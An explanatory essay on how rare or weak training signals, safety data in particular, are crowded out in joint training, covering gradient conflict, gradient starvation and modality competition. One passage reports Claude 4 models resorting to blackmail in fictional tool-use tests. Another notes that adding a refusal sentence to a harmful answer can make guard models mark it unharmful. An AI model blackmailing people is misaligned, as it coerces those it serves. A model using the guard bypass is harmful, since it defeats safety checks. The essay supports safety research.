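# Why weak training signals get crowded out in joint training, and what that means for safety objectives

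## What joint training is and how a signal can be weak

Joint training means training one neural network on several tasks, data types or rewards at the same time, using the same parameters for all of them. Large language models are trained this way, so one network learns to write code, do mathematics, hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. Training on one task often helps the network learn the others. Sometimes, though, there is crowding out, which means the network learns a task less well alongside other tasks than it would have learned it alone from the same number of examples. This matters for safety because the data that teaches a model to refuse or to behave well is usually a small part of the training data.

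A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and a large model has billions of them. To train a model, developers define a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are far from the desired ones. For text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the parameters a short way in the direction opposite the gradient, and the learning rate controls the size of each step.

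The simplest way to train a model on several tasks is to minimize the sum of their losses. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the typical formulation. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each task contributes its own gradient to every training step, and that contribution is the task's training signal. Language model developers usually combine examples from many sources into one training mixture and draw batches from it, rather than writing a separate loss for each task. A source's share of the mixture, called its mixing ratio, then acts as the weight on that source's loss.

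Researchers have long disagreed about whether training a network on many tasks together helps or hurts its performance. Kurin and colleagues cite some studies in which jointly trained networks outperformed separate networks for each task, and others in which they did worse. They also list proposed explanations for the worse results: gradients that point in conflicting directions, training losses of unequal size, and tasks that compete for the network's capacity.

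### Where safety enters

Language models are trained in stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large and varied body of text. Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialized data such as code, mathematics and instructions, mixed with general text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes the better ones more likely. An answer's advantage is how far its score is above or below the average for that prompt.

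The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage of its open model family, Olmo 3, so we can compare the amount of safety data with the rest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining. For the smaller of the two reasoning models, SFT used 2,268,468 prompts, of which 89,642 (about 4%) came from safety datasets. The next stage was preference tuning, which trains the model to favor the better of two answers, and 11,881 of its 200,000 prompts (about 6%) were for safety. The roughly 105,000 RL prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. These percentages are shares of prompts, and the safety share of tokens could be quite different because reasoning traces for mathematics can be very long.

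That model's safety score rose despite the low share. On the developers' evaluations, it was 65.8 after SFT, 67.7 after preference tuning and 70.7 after RL, which had no safety prompts of its own.

Most safety signals still enter after pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists fine-tuning on curated safety datasets, RL from human or AI feedback, and RL with safety-specific rewards. The most common method during pretraining is filtering out harmful text, which doesn't add a safety signal. Newer proposals add one. *Beyond Safe Data* inserts short safety reflections into the pretraining text at regular intervals, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to an existing mix. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) trains on safety and utility examples together, in a common reasoning format, before SFT or RL begins. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes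 how Anthropic adds safety signals at several points, using synthetic documents about the principles its model Claude should follow, example conversations that apply them, and RL environments that reward harmless behavior.

### What one step does to each task

A short calculation shows how these signals meet inside the network. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of task $i$'s loss $L_i$, $w_j$ the weight of task $j$ in the mixture, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters by $-\eta \sum_j w_j g_j$. For a small step, the change in $L_i$ is roughly the inner product of $g_i$ with that movement:

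$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta \sum_j w_j \langle g_i, g_j \rangle$$

The inner product of two gradients multiplies them parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. *Measuring and Harnessing Transference in Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty, Amid and colleagues, 2020) uses this approximation to estimate how a step on one task affects the loss of another. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses it to pick training examples that will improve a chosen skill.

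The term with $j = i$ is the task's own contribution, $-\eta w_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2$, and it always lowers the loss. The sign of every other term depends on the cosine between the two gradients. If the cosine is positive, the other task's step also lowers $L_i$; if it is negative, the gradients conflict and the step raises $L_i$; and if it is near zero, the tasks are independent to a first approximation. Imbalance depends only on the gradients' lengths, so one gradient can be ten times longer than another at any angle.

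An invented example shows how imbalance and conflict combine. Two tasks have equal weights, but the weak task's gradient has length 1 and the strong task's has length 10. The gradients conflict slightly, with a cosine of −0.1. The weak task's own gradient contributes progress on that task proportional to 1 × 1 = 1. The strong task's gradient contributes 1 × 10 × (−0.1) = −1, so the weak task makes no progress. The strong task loses one percent of its progress. If the gradients had been equally long, each task would have lost a tenth at the same angle.

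If the cosine between a strong task's gradient and a weak task's gradient is zero, the strong task has no first-order effect on the weak task's loss, and the weak task learns about as fast as it would have alone with the same weight. The difference in gradient size can still slow the weak task in at least two indirect ways, through the learning rate and through the optimizer. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) measured large differences in gradient size between tasks and points out that developers must set the learning rate low enough for the largest gradients, which leaves tasks with small gradients under-trained. The optimizer matters because language models usually train with Adam, which, as Xia and colleagues write it out, divides each parameter's step by the root of a running average of its squared gradients. When a weak task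 trains alone, that average is small, so Adam scales its steps up. In a mixture, the strong task raises the average in every parameter both tasks use, which shrinks the weak task's share of the step.

The formula also covers only one small step. Fifty and colleagues note that a fuller approximation includes the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, show why this matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model by RL on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, one after another. Its mathematics score reached 66.49, then fell to 57.66 over the two later stages. Yet in a separate joint run on all four domains, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed near zero. Part of the explanation is that the whole-model figure averaged over individual modules,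 which showed steady conflict or steady agreement. Curvature is another part. Once a task has converged, its gradient is close to zero, so the first-order term is small whichever way the parameters move, but a small move in a direction where the loss curves sharply can still do damage. A near-zero inner product is therefore weak evidence that two tasks do not affect each other.

### Ways a signal can be weak

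The simplest way for a signal to be weak is to be rare. A source with few examples has a small $w_i$ and contributes to the gradient in few batches. The safety data in Olmo 3 is weak in this sense.

A signal can also have a small gradient on each example for reasons unrelated to its importance. Xia and colleagues found that when the loss is averaged over the tokens of an answer, longer answers have smaller gradients. If safety examples are mostly short refusals, this effect would make their gradients larger. Scarce safety data therefore doesn't imply small per-example safety gradients.

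Some signals are slow to learn because the network must first build some intermediate representation, and progress comes only after many steps. Developers who end a run or lower the learning rate when the total loss flattens may do so before the network starts improving on a slow task.

A signal may also be redundant with an easier cue. Suppose every dangerous request in a dataset contains the word "bomb". A model that refuses whenever it sees the word already has a low loss, so little gradient remains to teach it to judge the user's intent. This is called gradient starvation. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such ambiguity in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models chose a ship for a trading run, and in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples the most profitable choice also followed a written charter. The examples therefore couldn't teach a model which motive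 to have, and earlier midtraining decided it. When the two motives later led to different choices, a model that had read documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time.

The last kind of weak signal occurs in RL. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, however bad the answers are. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result, that the expected gradient for an input has an upper bound proportional to the standard deviation of its reward raised to the power 2/3. A model that complies with a harmful request in every sample is in this position, and it is the model that most needs correction. Adam does not fix this, because it rescales the batch as a whole,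 and inputs with more varied rewards dominate the batch. A little SFT before RL can fix it. On some datasets, RL after SFT on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward that it reached after SFT on all of them. Olmo's RL training drops groups of answers with identical rewards and fills the batch with others, which saves computation but also removes any prompt whose answers never vary in score.

### The test for crowding out

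A signal can be weak without being crowded out. For example, a reward that never varies would teach a model nothing even if it were the only training signal. We can test for crowding out by training one copy of the model on the mixture and another, from the same starting point, on the weak signal alone, with both copies seeing the weak signal's examples equally often. If the copy trained on the mixture does worse on that signal, the other signals reduced what the model learned from it.

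Equal exposure is hard to achieve in practice. A source that makes up 4% of a mixture gets one twenty-fifth of the exposure it would get if it were the only source in a run of the same length. Comparing the jointly trained model with a specialist, a copy trained on one domain for a full run, therefore doesn't separate the effects of scarcity from those of interference.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the test in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four tasks separately, mixed together, and in successive stages. The figures are accuracies in percent.

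| Task | SFT alone | SFT mixed | SFT in stages | RL alone | RL mixed | RL in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84.4 | 84.6 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.6 |
| Science | 43.5 | 38.9 | 31.1 | 48.5 | 43.2 | 49.3 |
| Logic | 35.0 | 34.0 | 9.0 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 43.0 |
| Code | 15.8 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.3 |

Science scores drop by about five points in the mixture under both methods, while most of the other differences are within the noise. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but so would training on fewer science examples, so the result is evidence of crowding out only if exposure to science examples was equal.

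The staged SFT column shows forgetting, in which later training damages a skill the model had at an earlier checkpoint. Logic accuracy drops to 9.0, far below the untrained model's 31.0. This differs from crowding out, in which the model never fully learns the skill. According to Zhu and colleagues, RL avoids forgetting because different RL tasks produce parameter changes with near-zero cosine similarity. That explanation seems incomplete, given the mathematics losses that Ding and colleagues measured.

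Limited capacity is harder to separate, because a network too small for all its tasks would also fail the comparison. One can check whether the same network can hold both skills under a different training schedule. The network in the experiment by Ding and colleagues could, since a short return to mathematics brought the score back to 66.04 with limited changes in the other domains.

A signal can also lose out when it directly conflicts with another, and the larger signal doesn't always win. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of their 8,192 ambiguous examples (2%) with ones that put profit first, the charter-trained model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, despite 190 million tokens of midtraining. Those 164 examples came later in training and were the only part of the fine-tuning data that distinguished the two motives.

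Poor coverage, by contrast, shows up in both runs, because training on the safety data alone doesn't add the situations it is missing. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame poor coverage for Claude 4 models resorting to blackmail in fictional tests. Nearly all of the safety training had been ordinary chat, while the tests had the model acting through software tools. Adding tool definitions to the safety environments substantially reduced the misbehavior, even when the request didn't call for those tools. Alignment also kept improving during RL, which would be surprising if other training were crowding out the safety signal.

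Published training recipes such as Olmo 3's show that safety data can be rare. They don't show whether its gradients are small or slow to take effect, whether easier cues make it redundant, or how often its rewards fail to vary. A further question is whether models learn safety signals worse in the mixture than they would alone.

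## How a feature learned first removes the gradient for the others

The example of the word "bomb" illustrates gradient starvation. Once a model can get the training examples right using an easy cue, those examples provide little gradient for learning anything else. This happens because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, gives less weight to examples the model already gets right.

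### The error factor

Take a model that sorts inputs into two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Its raw output $f$, the logit, is positive when the model favors the first class and negative when it favors the second. The margin $m = yf$ is then positive when the model is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. The cross-entropy loss on one example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$ is

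$$\nabla_\theta L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_\theta m$$

The fraction is the probability the model still assigns to the wrong class. It scales the example's whole gradient, including the part that would teach the model a feature it hasn't learned yet. At a margin of 0, the fraction is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised the margin to 5, the fraction is about 0.0067, so a second feature in the same example receives about 75 times less gradient than it did at the start. A language model chooses among many tokens rather than two classes, but the gradient through the correct token's logit similarly scales with one minus that token's probability.

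The factor never reaches zero, so longer training helps a little. But with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, going from a margin of 5 to 10 takes over 140 times as many steps as going from 0 to 5.

Starvation also requires one feature to be learned faster than the other. Two equally strong features would grow together and each contribute half the margin. Suppose a linear model starts with zero weights and the easy feature's input values are three times as large as the weak feature's. The easy feature's contribution to the margin then grows nine times as fast, because its weight grows three times as fast and is multiplied by an input three times as large. When the margin reaches 5, the easy feature contributes 4.5 and the weak feature 0.5. Given an input with only the weak feature, the model assigns the correct class a probability of 62%. If it had trained for the same number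 of steps on the weak feature alone, that probability would have been 93%. This is crowding out in the strict sense, because the model has had the same exposure to the weak feature in both cases.

### The first theorem and the cats and dogs

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term. They analyzed a network with one hidden layer. Every example of one class contained feature A, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contained feature B. Neither feature appeared in the other class, so either was enough to identify the class. They proved that when the model first reaches a confidence of $1-\delta$ on every example of the class, its confidence on an input with only feature B is at most

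$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)}}$$

If training stops at 99.99% confidence and B appears in a tenth of the examples, the bound is 72%. If B appears in 1% of them, the bound is 52%, which is close to chance. Some of this gap is due to B's rarity, but most of it is due to starvation. In a simplified version of the model with a fixed output weight, B would have reached about 99.9% in the first case if it had appeared equally often without A.

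The proof needs strong assumptions, including that each hidden neuron responds to only one class from the start, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues also ran an experiment with an ordinary deep network. They brightened every photo of a dog, darkened every photo of a cat, and trained the network to tell the two apart. It correctly classified 100% of test photos altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. The training photos still showed whiskers and body shapes, but the network had relied on brightness.

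### The formal theory

Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea further in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), using two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fit between the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. The curve didn't return with longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the Adam optimizer or a different architecture.

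Their theory covers two classes and treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters. This approximation works for extremely wide networks, whose parameters barely move during training. In the theory, a feature is a direction in parameter space rather than something visible like a color. To find the features, one computes the gradient of the logit for each training example, multiplies it by the example's label, and stacks the results into a matrix. The singular value decomposition of that matrix, $USV^T$, gives the features as the rows of $V^T$. The singular value $s_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and column $j$ of $U$ lists how much of it each example contains. The response $z_j$ measures how much the model uses the feature, and $z_j^*$ is its value at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

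$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

That is, if feature $i$ were stronger, the trained model would use feature $j$ less.

Theorem 2 proves that this happens for two features with $s_1^2 > s_2^2$ when $U$ is a two-by-two rotation matrix and the sine $\delta$ of its rotation angle is small. Each example, or block of examples, then contains mostly one feature and a small amount $\delta$ of the other. The proof keeps only first-order terms in $\delta$, and the resulting derivative is proportional to $\delta$, so there is no starvation if no example contains both features. In a numerical check with two data points and a larger overlap, Pezeshki and colleagues found that the response to the second feature fell steadily as they raised the strength of the first from 2 to 6 and kept the second at 2.

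### Spectral decoupling

The theory suggested a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the logits:

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i f_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f_i^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A model can lower its loss on an example either by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. The penalty discourages the first option, because higher confidence means larger logits on every example with the familiar feature. In the linearized theory, with the penalty, each example's error factor evolves independently of the others, and all the examples settle at the same moderate margin, about 3.4 for $\lambda = 0.01$. An easy feature alone usually gives some examples a much larger margin than others, so the network has to use weaker features to even out the margins.

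Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on image classifiers that are small by current standards. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images altered to fool the network | 30.1 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-100, images altered to fool the network | 14.3 | 24.9 |
| Digits whose color usually points to the wrong class | 23.7 | 68.4 |
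| Hair color in celebrity photos, worst-scoring group | 40.4 | 83.2 |

Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR images stayed the same or rose slightly. In the digit task, color matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, and random label errors capped accuracy at 75%. The network trained with the penalty still learned color. When the digits were erased and only the color was left, it scored 9.4%, the same as the network trained without the penalty, but it was much less confident, so digit shape could outweigh color when both were present. In the celebrity photos, blond men made up 0.85% of the training data. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group but lowered average accuracy by three points.

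The last two results are weaker evidence than they look. For the digits, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the training settings on the test environment. For the photos, they used a modified penalty with four settings and chose the values that gave the highest worst-group accuracy. A developer who doesn't know which shortcut to look for couldn't choose settings in either way.

Penalties can also suppress the features a developer wants. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyzed five penalties on the weights of a linear model, though not spectral decoupling. Some shrank the weights of genuine causes along with those of shortcuts. Others, including the common L1 penalty, could make the model rely more on the shortcut. Changing the loss may not be necessary, since *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to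 Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that larger learning rates also make models less dependent on spurious correlations. One attempt to use spectral decoupling in RL for language models failed.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The 2020 theorem concerns which features the model uses at the end of training. It does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training, as *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out. Li and Su (2026) prove a simple bound on the gradient in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*. If a model adds the outputs of two branches, the gradient reaching the second branch is at most the root-mean-square prediction error times a term for how sensitive that branch's output is to its parameters. The second branch can therefore learn little once the first has made the error small. The bound holds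 without linearizing the network.

Li and Su studied classifiers of tissue slides, where the diagnosis can depend on both which cells are present and how they are arranged. They shuffled the positions of the image patches without changing the patches themselves. Several models designed to use spatial layout performed almost as well as before, so they had hardly been using it. This fits starvation, but the models may have ignored layout for other reasons. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tracked gradient sizes in networks with several input types and found that the dominant input quickly reduced the shared loss, after which the weaker input's gradient faded early.

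Another limit of the theory is that it relies on linearization, as does the proof in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) that networks learn a spurious feature faster early in training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) avoid it in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their data, the label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, so neither predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining inputs are noise. A two-layer network learns the shortcut first. Early on, the real rule just grows from a smaller start. Later, once the network's average margin $\bar\gamma$ is large, the real rule's growth shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, roughly the error factor again. After training on about as many examples as it would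 need to learn the rule without the shortcut, the network gets nearly every example right when the shortcut agrees with the label and nearly every one wrong when it doesn't.

This proof requires counterexamples to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept their share constant and large enough, the network in their simulations eventually learned the real rule. It also kept the shortcut, in a separate set of neurons. (Deeper image networks don't split so neatly: *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found shortcut learning spread across all the layers.)

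Counterexamples help because the error factor is largest where the model is wrong. Suppose 2% of the examples contradict the shortcut and have a margin of −5, while the other 98% have a margin of 5. The counterexamples have an error factor of 0.993 and account for three quarters of the total error. In a simplified version of LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the shortcut stops growing when its margin reaches $\log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the share of counterexamples. For a 2% share, this is 3.9. The real rule keeps growing, but more slowly when counterexamples are rarer. Cutting their share from 10% to 1% reduces the rule's growth rate by a factor of about four.

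*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) uses the same name for a different mechanism in transformers, the usual architecture for language models. In a transformer, attention weights control how much the model draws on each earlier token, and the gradient for an attention score is proportional to the attention weight. If the model attends almost entirely to symbols such as "=" and ";", a relevant variable name gets almost no gradient, even while the model is still making large errors. In a small transformer trained on synthetic code, the gradients for variable names stayed low for a while and then surged. The weak signal was only delayed, but ending the run early would have made the problem look permanent.

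### When starvation helps

Ignoring weaker features may sometimes improve performance on test data. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggested that starvation may partly explain why large networks generalize well, because it keeps them from learning the quirks of individual examples. Pezeshki and colleagues likewise conjectured that it prevents overfitting when the strongest features in the training data also work on the test data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves the related result that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

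Pezeshki and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a chess book marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network can predict every move by following the arrows, so training doesn't push it to learn chess, and it fails when the arrows are missing. Safety training is especially exposed to this problem, because people who want a harmful answer look for wording that the training data didn't cover.

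### Which safety data meets the condition

Each example has its own error factor, so a strong feature can remove the gradient for a weak one only on examples that both help explain. Much of the safety data in a training mixture doesn't meet this condition because its prompts are separate from those in the other data. For example, a model can reach a margin of 5 on mathematics problems without reducing its error on dangerous requests. If it then learns to refuse less well than it would have from the safety data alone, the cause must be something else, such as gradient conflict or a difference in gradient size.

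Within the safety data, however, a surface cue can often predict the right label. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of requests from a refusal dataset while keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 modified not to refuse turned down 3.6% of these rewritten requests. After training on the original harmful requests alone, it refused all the rewritten ones, which isn't surprising because a model can fit data that contains only refusals by refusing everything. But even when harmless requests with helpful answers made up 80% of the total training weight, the model still refused 71% of the rewritten requests.

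General harmless data has little effect on the cue because it rarely shares wording with the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues therefore compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless requests that matched the wording of the harmful ones. The Llama model refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems with the general data and 1% with the matched data. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%. However, the share of harmful requests that got past the model on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Xue and colleagues did not measure how the gradients changed during training, so starvation is a plausible explanation but not an established one. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) proposes a similar account, in which stock refusal phrases become associated with the surface wording of harmful prompts rather than their intent. The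 easy feature can also be in the answer itself, as when the first few words determine whether it is a refusal.

Guard models, which check other models' answers for harmful content, are an even clearer case. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined a common training set with 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 were refusals, all labelled "unharmful". A guard can therefore get half of these answers right by spotting a refusal, without learning to check whether the rest of the answer is harmful. Feng and colleagues found that adding a refusal sentence to a harmful answer could make guards classify it as unharmful. Guards trained on a more varied set of safe answers were much less likely to make this mistake.

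The ship-trading experiment by Baines and colleagues also meets the condition, because profit and the charter explained the same choices. A few examples put profit first, and large errors on them would explain why they had so much influence.

Developers can also use a related effect to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait in its training data. In inoculation prompting, they include an instruction to show the trait in the training prompts. The instruction already makes the trait likely, so less error remains to push the parameters toward it, and the model shows the trait less when the instruction is absent. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) works this out formally for preference tuning. The experiments in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) covered only SFT, and they suggest that an inoculated model may still show the trait when something in the prompt triggers it.

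## Competition between modalities in one network

A modality is a type of input, such as images, sound or text. A network that receives several modalities at once may quickly learn to use one and leave the parts that process the others undertrained. This is called modality competition. It provides some of the cleanest evidence of crowding out because every training example contains every modality, so a network trained on images and sound sees as many images as one trained on images alone.

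### Worse results from more information

In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognize 400 kinds of human action in video clips. Each modality had its own encoder, a sub-network that turned the input into a list of features, and a shared classifier combined the features. The figures are accuracies in percent. Optical flow records how each part of the picture moves between frames.

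| Inputs | Trained together | Best single input |
|---|---|---|
| Images and sound | 71.4 | 72.6 (images) |
| Images and optical flow | 71.3 | 72.6 (images) |
| Sound and optical flow | 58.3 | 62.1 (optical flow) |
| All three | 70.0 | 72.6 (images) |

These results are surprising because the joint network could have matched the image network by giving the other features a weight of zero. Wang and colleagues attributed them mostly to overfitting. The network trained on images and sound did better than the image network on the training clips but worse on new ones. Sound overfitted soonest and images last, so no single training schedule suited both. Standard remedies for overfitting gained at most 0.3 points over images alone.

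Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own classifier and loss in addition to the shared ones. Each loss is weighted in proportion to $G/O^2$, where $G$ is how much the loss on held-out data improved over a stretch of training and $O$ is how much the gap between held-out and training loss grew. With the weights recomputed during training, accuracy rose to 75.8%, about three points above images alone.

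Lower overall accuracy doesn't prove that an encoder learned less than it would have alone, so Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested each encoder in *Modality Competition*. They jointly trained a network to classify items from a picture and a text, then froze each encoder and measured how well its features worked without the other's. Both encoders did worse than encoders trained separately. For some classes, such as "fabric", the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero, although a network trained only on images had recognized them fairly well.

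### How chance picks the modality

Huang and colleagues also proved that this can happen in a simplified network. It has two modalities and uses late fusion, which means it combines them only after each encoder has finished. Its score for class $j$ is

$$f_j(X) = \sum_{l=1}^{m} \Big[\sigma(\langle w_{j,l,1}, X^1\rangle) + \sigma(\langle w_{j,l,2}, X^2\rangle)\Big]$$

where $X^1$ and $X^2$ are the two inputs and $w_{j,l,r}$ holds the weights of the $l$-th neuron for that class in modality $r$. The function $\sigma$ is zero for negative inputs, proportional to $x^q$ for small positive ones, with $q$ at least 3, and a straight line beyond that. Every class has one feature in each modality, and usually either feature is enough to identify the class. In a small fraction $\mu_r$ of examples, the feature in modality $r$ is too faint to be useful.

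The weights start out small and random, so some neurons happen to match their class's feature slightly better than others. Let $\Gamma$ be the best match among the neurons for one class in one modality. In the first phase of training, each step changes it by roughly

$$\Gamma \leftarrow \Gamma + \eta A\,\Gamma^{q-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is roughly constant. Because the exponent is at least 2, doubling $\Gamma$ at least quadruples its growth, and a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose $q = 3$, $A$ is the same for both modalities, and the matches start at 0.011 and 0.010. When the first reaches 1, the second is still at about 0.1. If both had started ten times smaller, the second would be at about 0.01.

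A stronger signal raises $A$, so the modality with the stronger signal usually wins. But Huang and colleagues prove that the other modality always has a non-negligible chance of starting far enough ahead to win instead. Chance affects each class separately, so the same network could learn to recognize dogs from pictures and trains from sound.

The growth equation has no term for the other modality, so in the first phase the slower modality only lags. The lag persists in the second phase because the cross-entropy gradient fades once the faster modality classifies the training examples correctly, and the slower modality has no other examples to learn from. The slower modality's $\Gamma$ stays near its starting value until training has almost converged.

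A network trained on modality $r$ alone reaches zero training error and a test error close to $\mu_r$, the share of examples with a faint feature. The joint network also reaches zero training error, but at least one of its encoders, used alone, is likely to have a test error of at least $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Huang and colleagues compare this to random guessing, which overstates the result, since random guessing has an error of $1 - 1/K$. An encoder that missed one class completely and recognized all the others would have an error of $1/K$.

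The test error of the joint network is approximately $p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$, where $p_r$ is the probability that modality $r$ gets ahead and $\mu_r$ is the fraction of examples in which that modality is too faint. For example, suppose pictures are too faint in 1% of examples and sound in 5%, and pictures get ahead for 80% of classes. The joint network then errs on 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8% of new examples, while a network trained on pictures alone errs on 1%. A network that had learned both would err only when both were too faint, which happens in 0.05% of examples if the two are independent.

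The proof covers only encoders with a single layer, a fixed output layer and a very large number of classes, so other causes may matter in deeper networks. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces the loss of a modality to neurons after the fusion point that each respond to features from several modalities, which entangles those features. Training the lost modality's encoder to imitate the encoder of the modality that survived reduced the problem.

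### Why the faster modality need not be the more useful one

*Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (Fernando, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-layer linear network that predicts a number from two modalities. Its weights start near zero. The network first learns to use one modality, then plateaus for a while with the other's weights still near zero before it learns to use both.

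For inputs A and B that are single numbers, we can estimate the length of this one-modality phase. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the covariances of the inputs with the target. While all the weights are small, each modality's weights grow exponentially at a rate proportional to its covariance, so if $c_A$ is larger, the network learns A first. From then on B grows at a rate proportional to $r_B$, its covariance with the part of the target that A leaves unexplained. The times at which the network learns them, $t_A$ and $t_B$, then satisfy

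$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} \approx 1 + \frac{c_A - c_B}{r_B}$$

An input's covariance with the target depends on its scale as well as its usefulness. Suppose the target equals A + 4B, where A and B are independent inputs with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The covariances are 9 for A and 4 for B, so the network learns A first. But B accounts for 16 of the target's 25 units of variance, and A for only 9. Fernando and colleagues call this mismatch superficial modality preference.

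Correlation between the inputs determines whether B is crowded out or just slow to learn. With independent inputs, the network takes 2.25 times as long to learn B as A, but it would take just as long to learn B without A. If the correlation between A and B is 0.8, A explains much of what B would explain, and $r_B$ falls from 4 to 1.44. The network then takes more than three times as long to learn B as it would without A.

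The one-modality phase also lasts longer when the network combines its inputs at a later layer. Each extra layer before the fusion point multiplies a weak encoder's gradient by another near-zero weight, so the encoder's weights take longer to start growing. Given enough data, a linear network eventually learns both inputs. But if it has more parameters than training examples, it may fit all the examples, including their noise, during the one-modality phase. No error then remains to drive learning of the other modality, so the bias is permanent.

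### Early damage that later training doesn't repair

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) tests whether nonlinear networks recover when one input is degraded early in training. The network received the left and right parts of small photographs through separate pathways, which merged in later layers. For the first part of training, the right-hand images were blurred to a quarter of their resolution. Training then continued for 180 epochs, or passes through the data, with sharp images on both sides. The two inputs were equally informative, so any imbalance at the end had to come from the blurring.

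The network did not recover. Kleinman and colleagues measured how much each unit in the last layer varied when they changed only the left image or only the right one. The units responded about equally to both images after normal training, but almost only to the left one after a long enough period of blur. Accuracy fell less sharply, because one side of a photograph is often enough to identify the object. The damage was larger in deeper networks.

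A second experiment kept both inputs sharp, but for part of training it took them from different photographs and used the label of one, chosen at random. Individual units then specialized in one input or the other, and few combined the two. The harm was greater in a video task that required the network to use the motion between two frames of the same clip. Pairing frames from unrelated clips early in training lowered the final accuracy by up to 20%.

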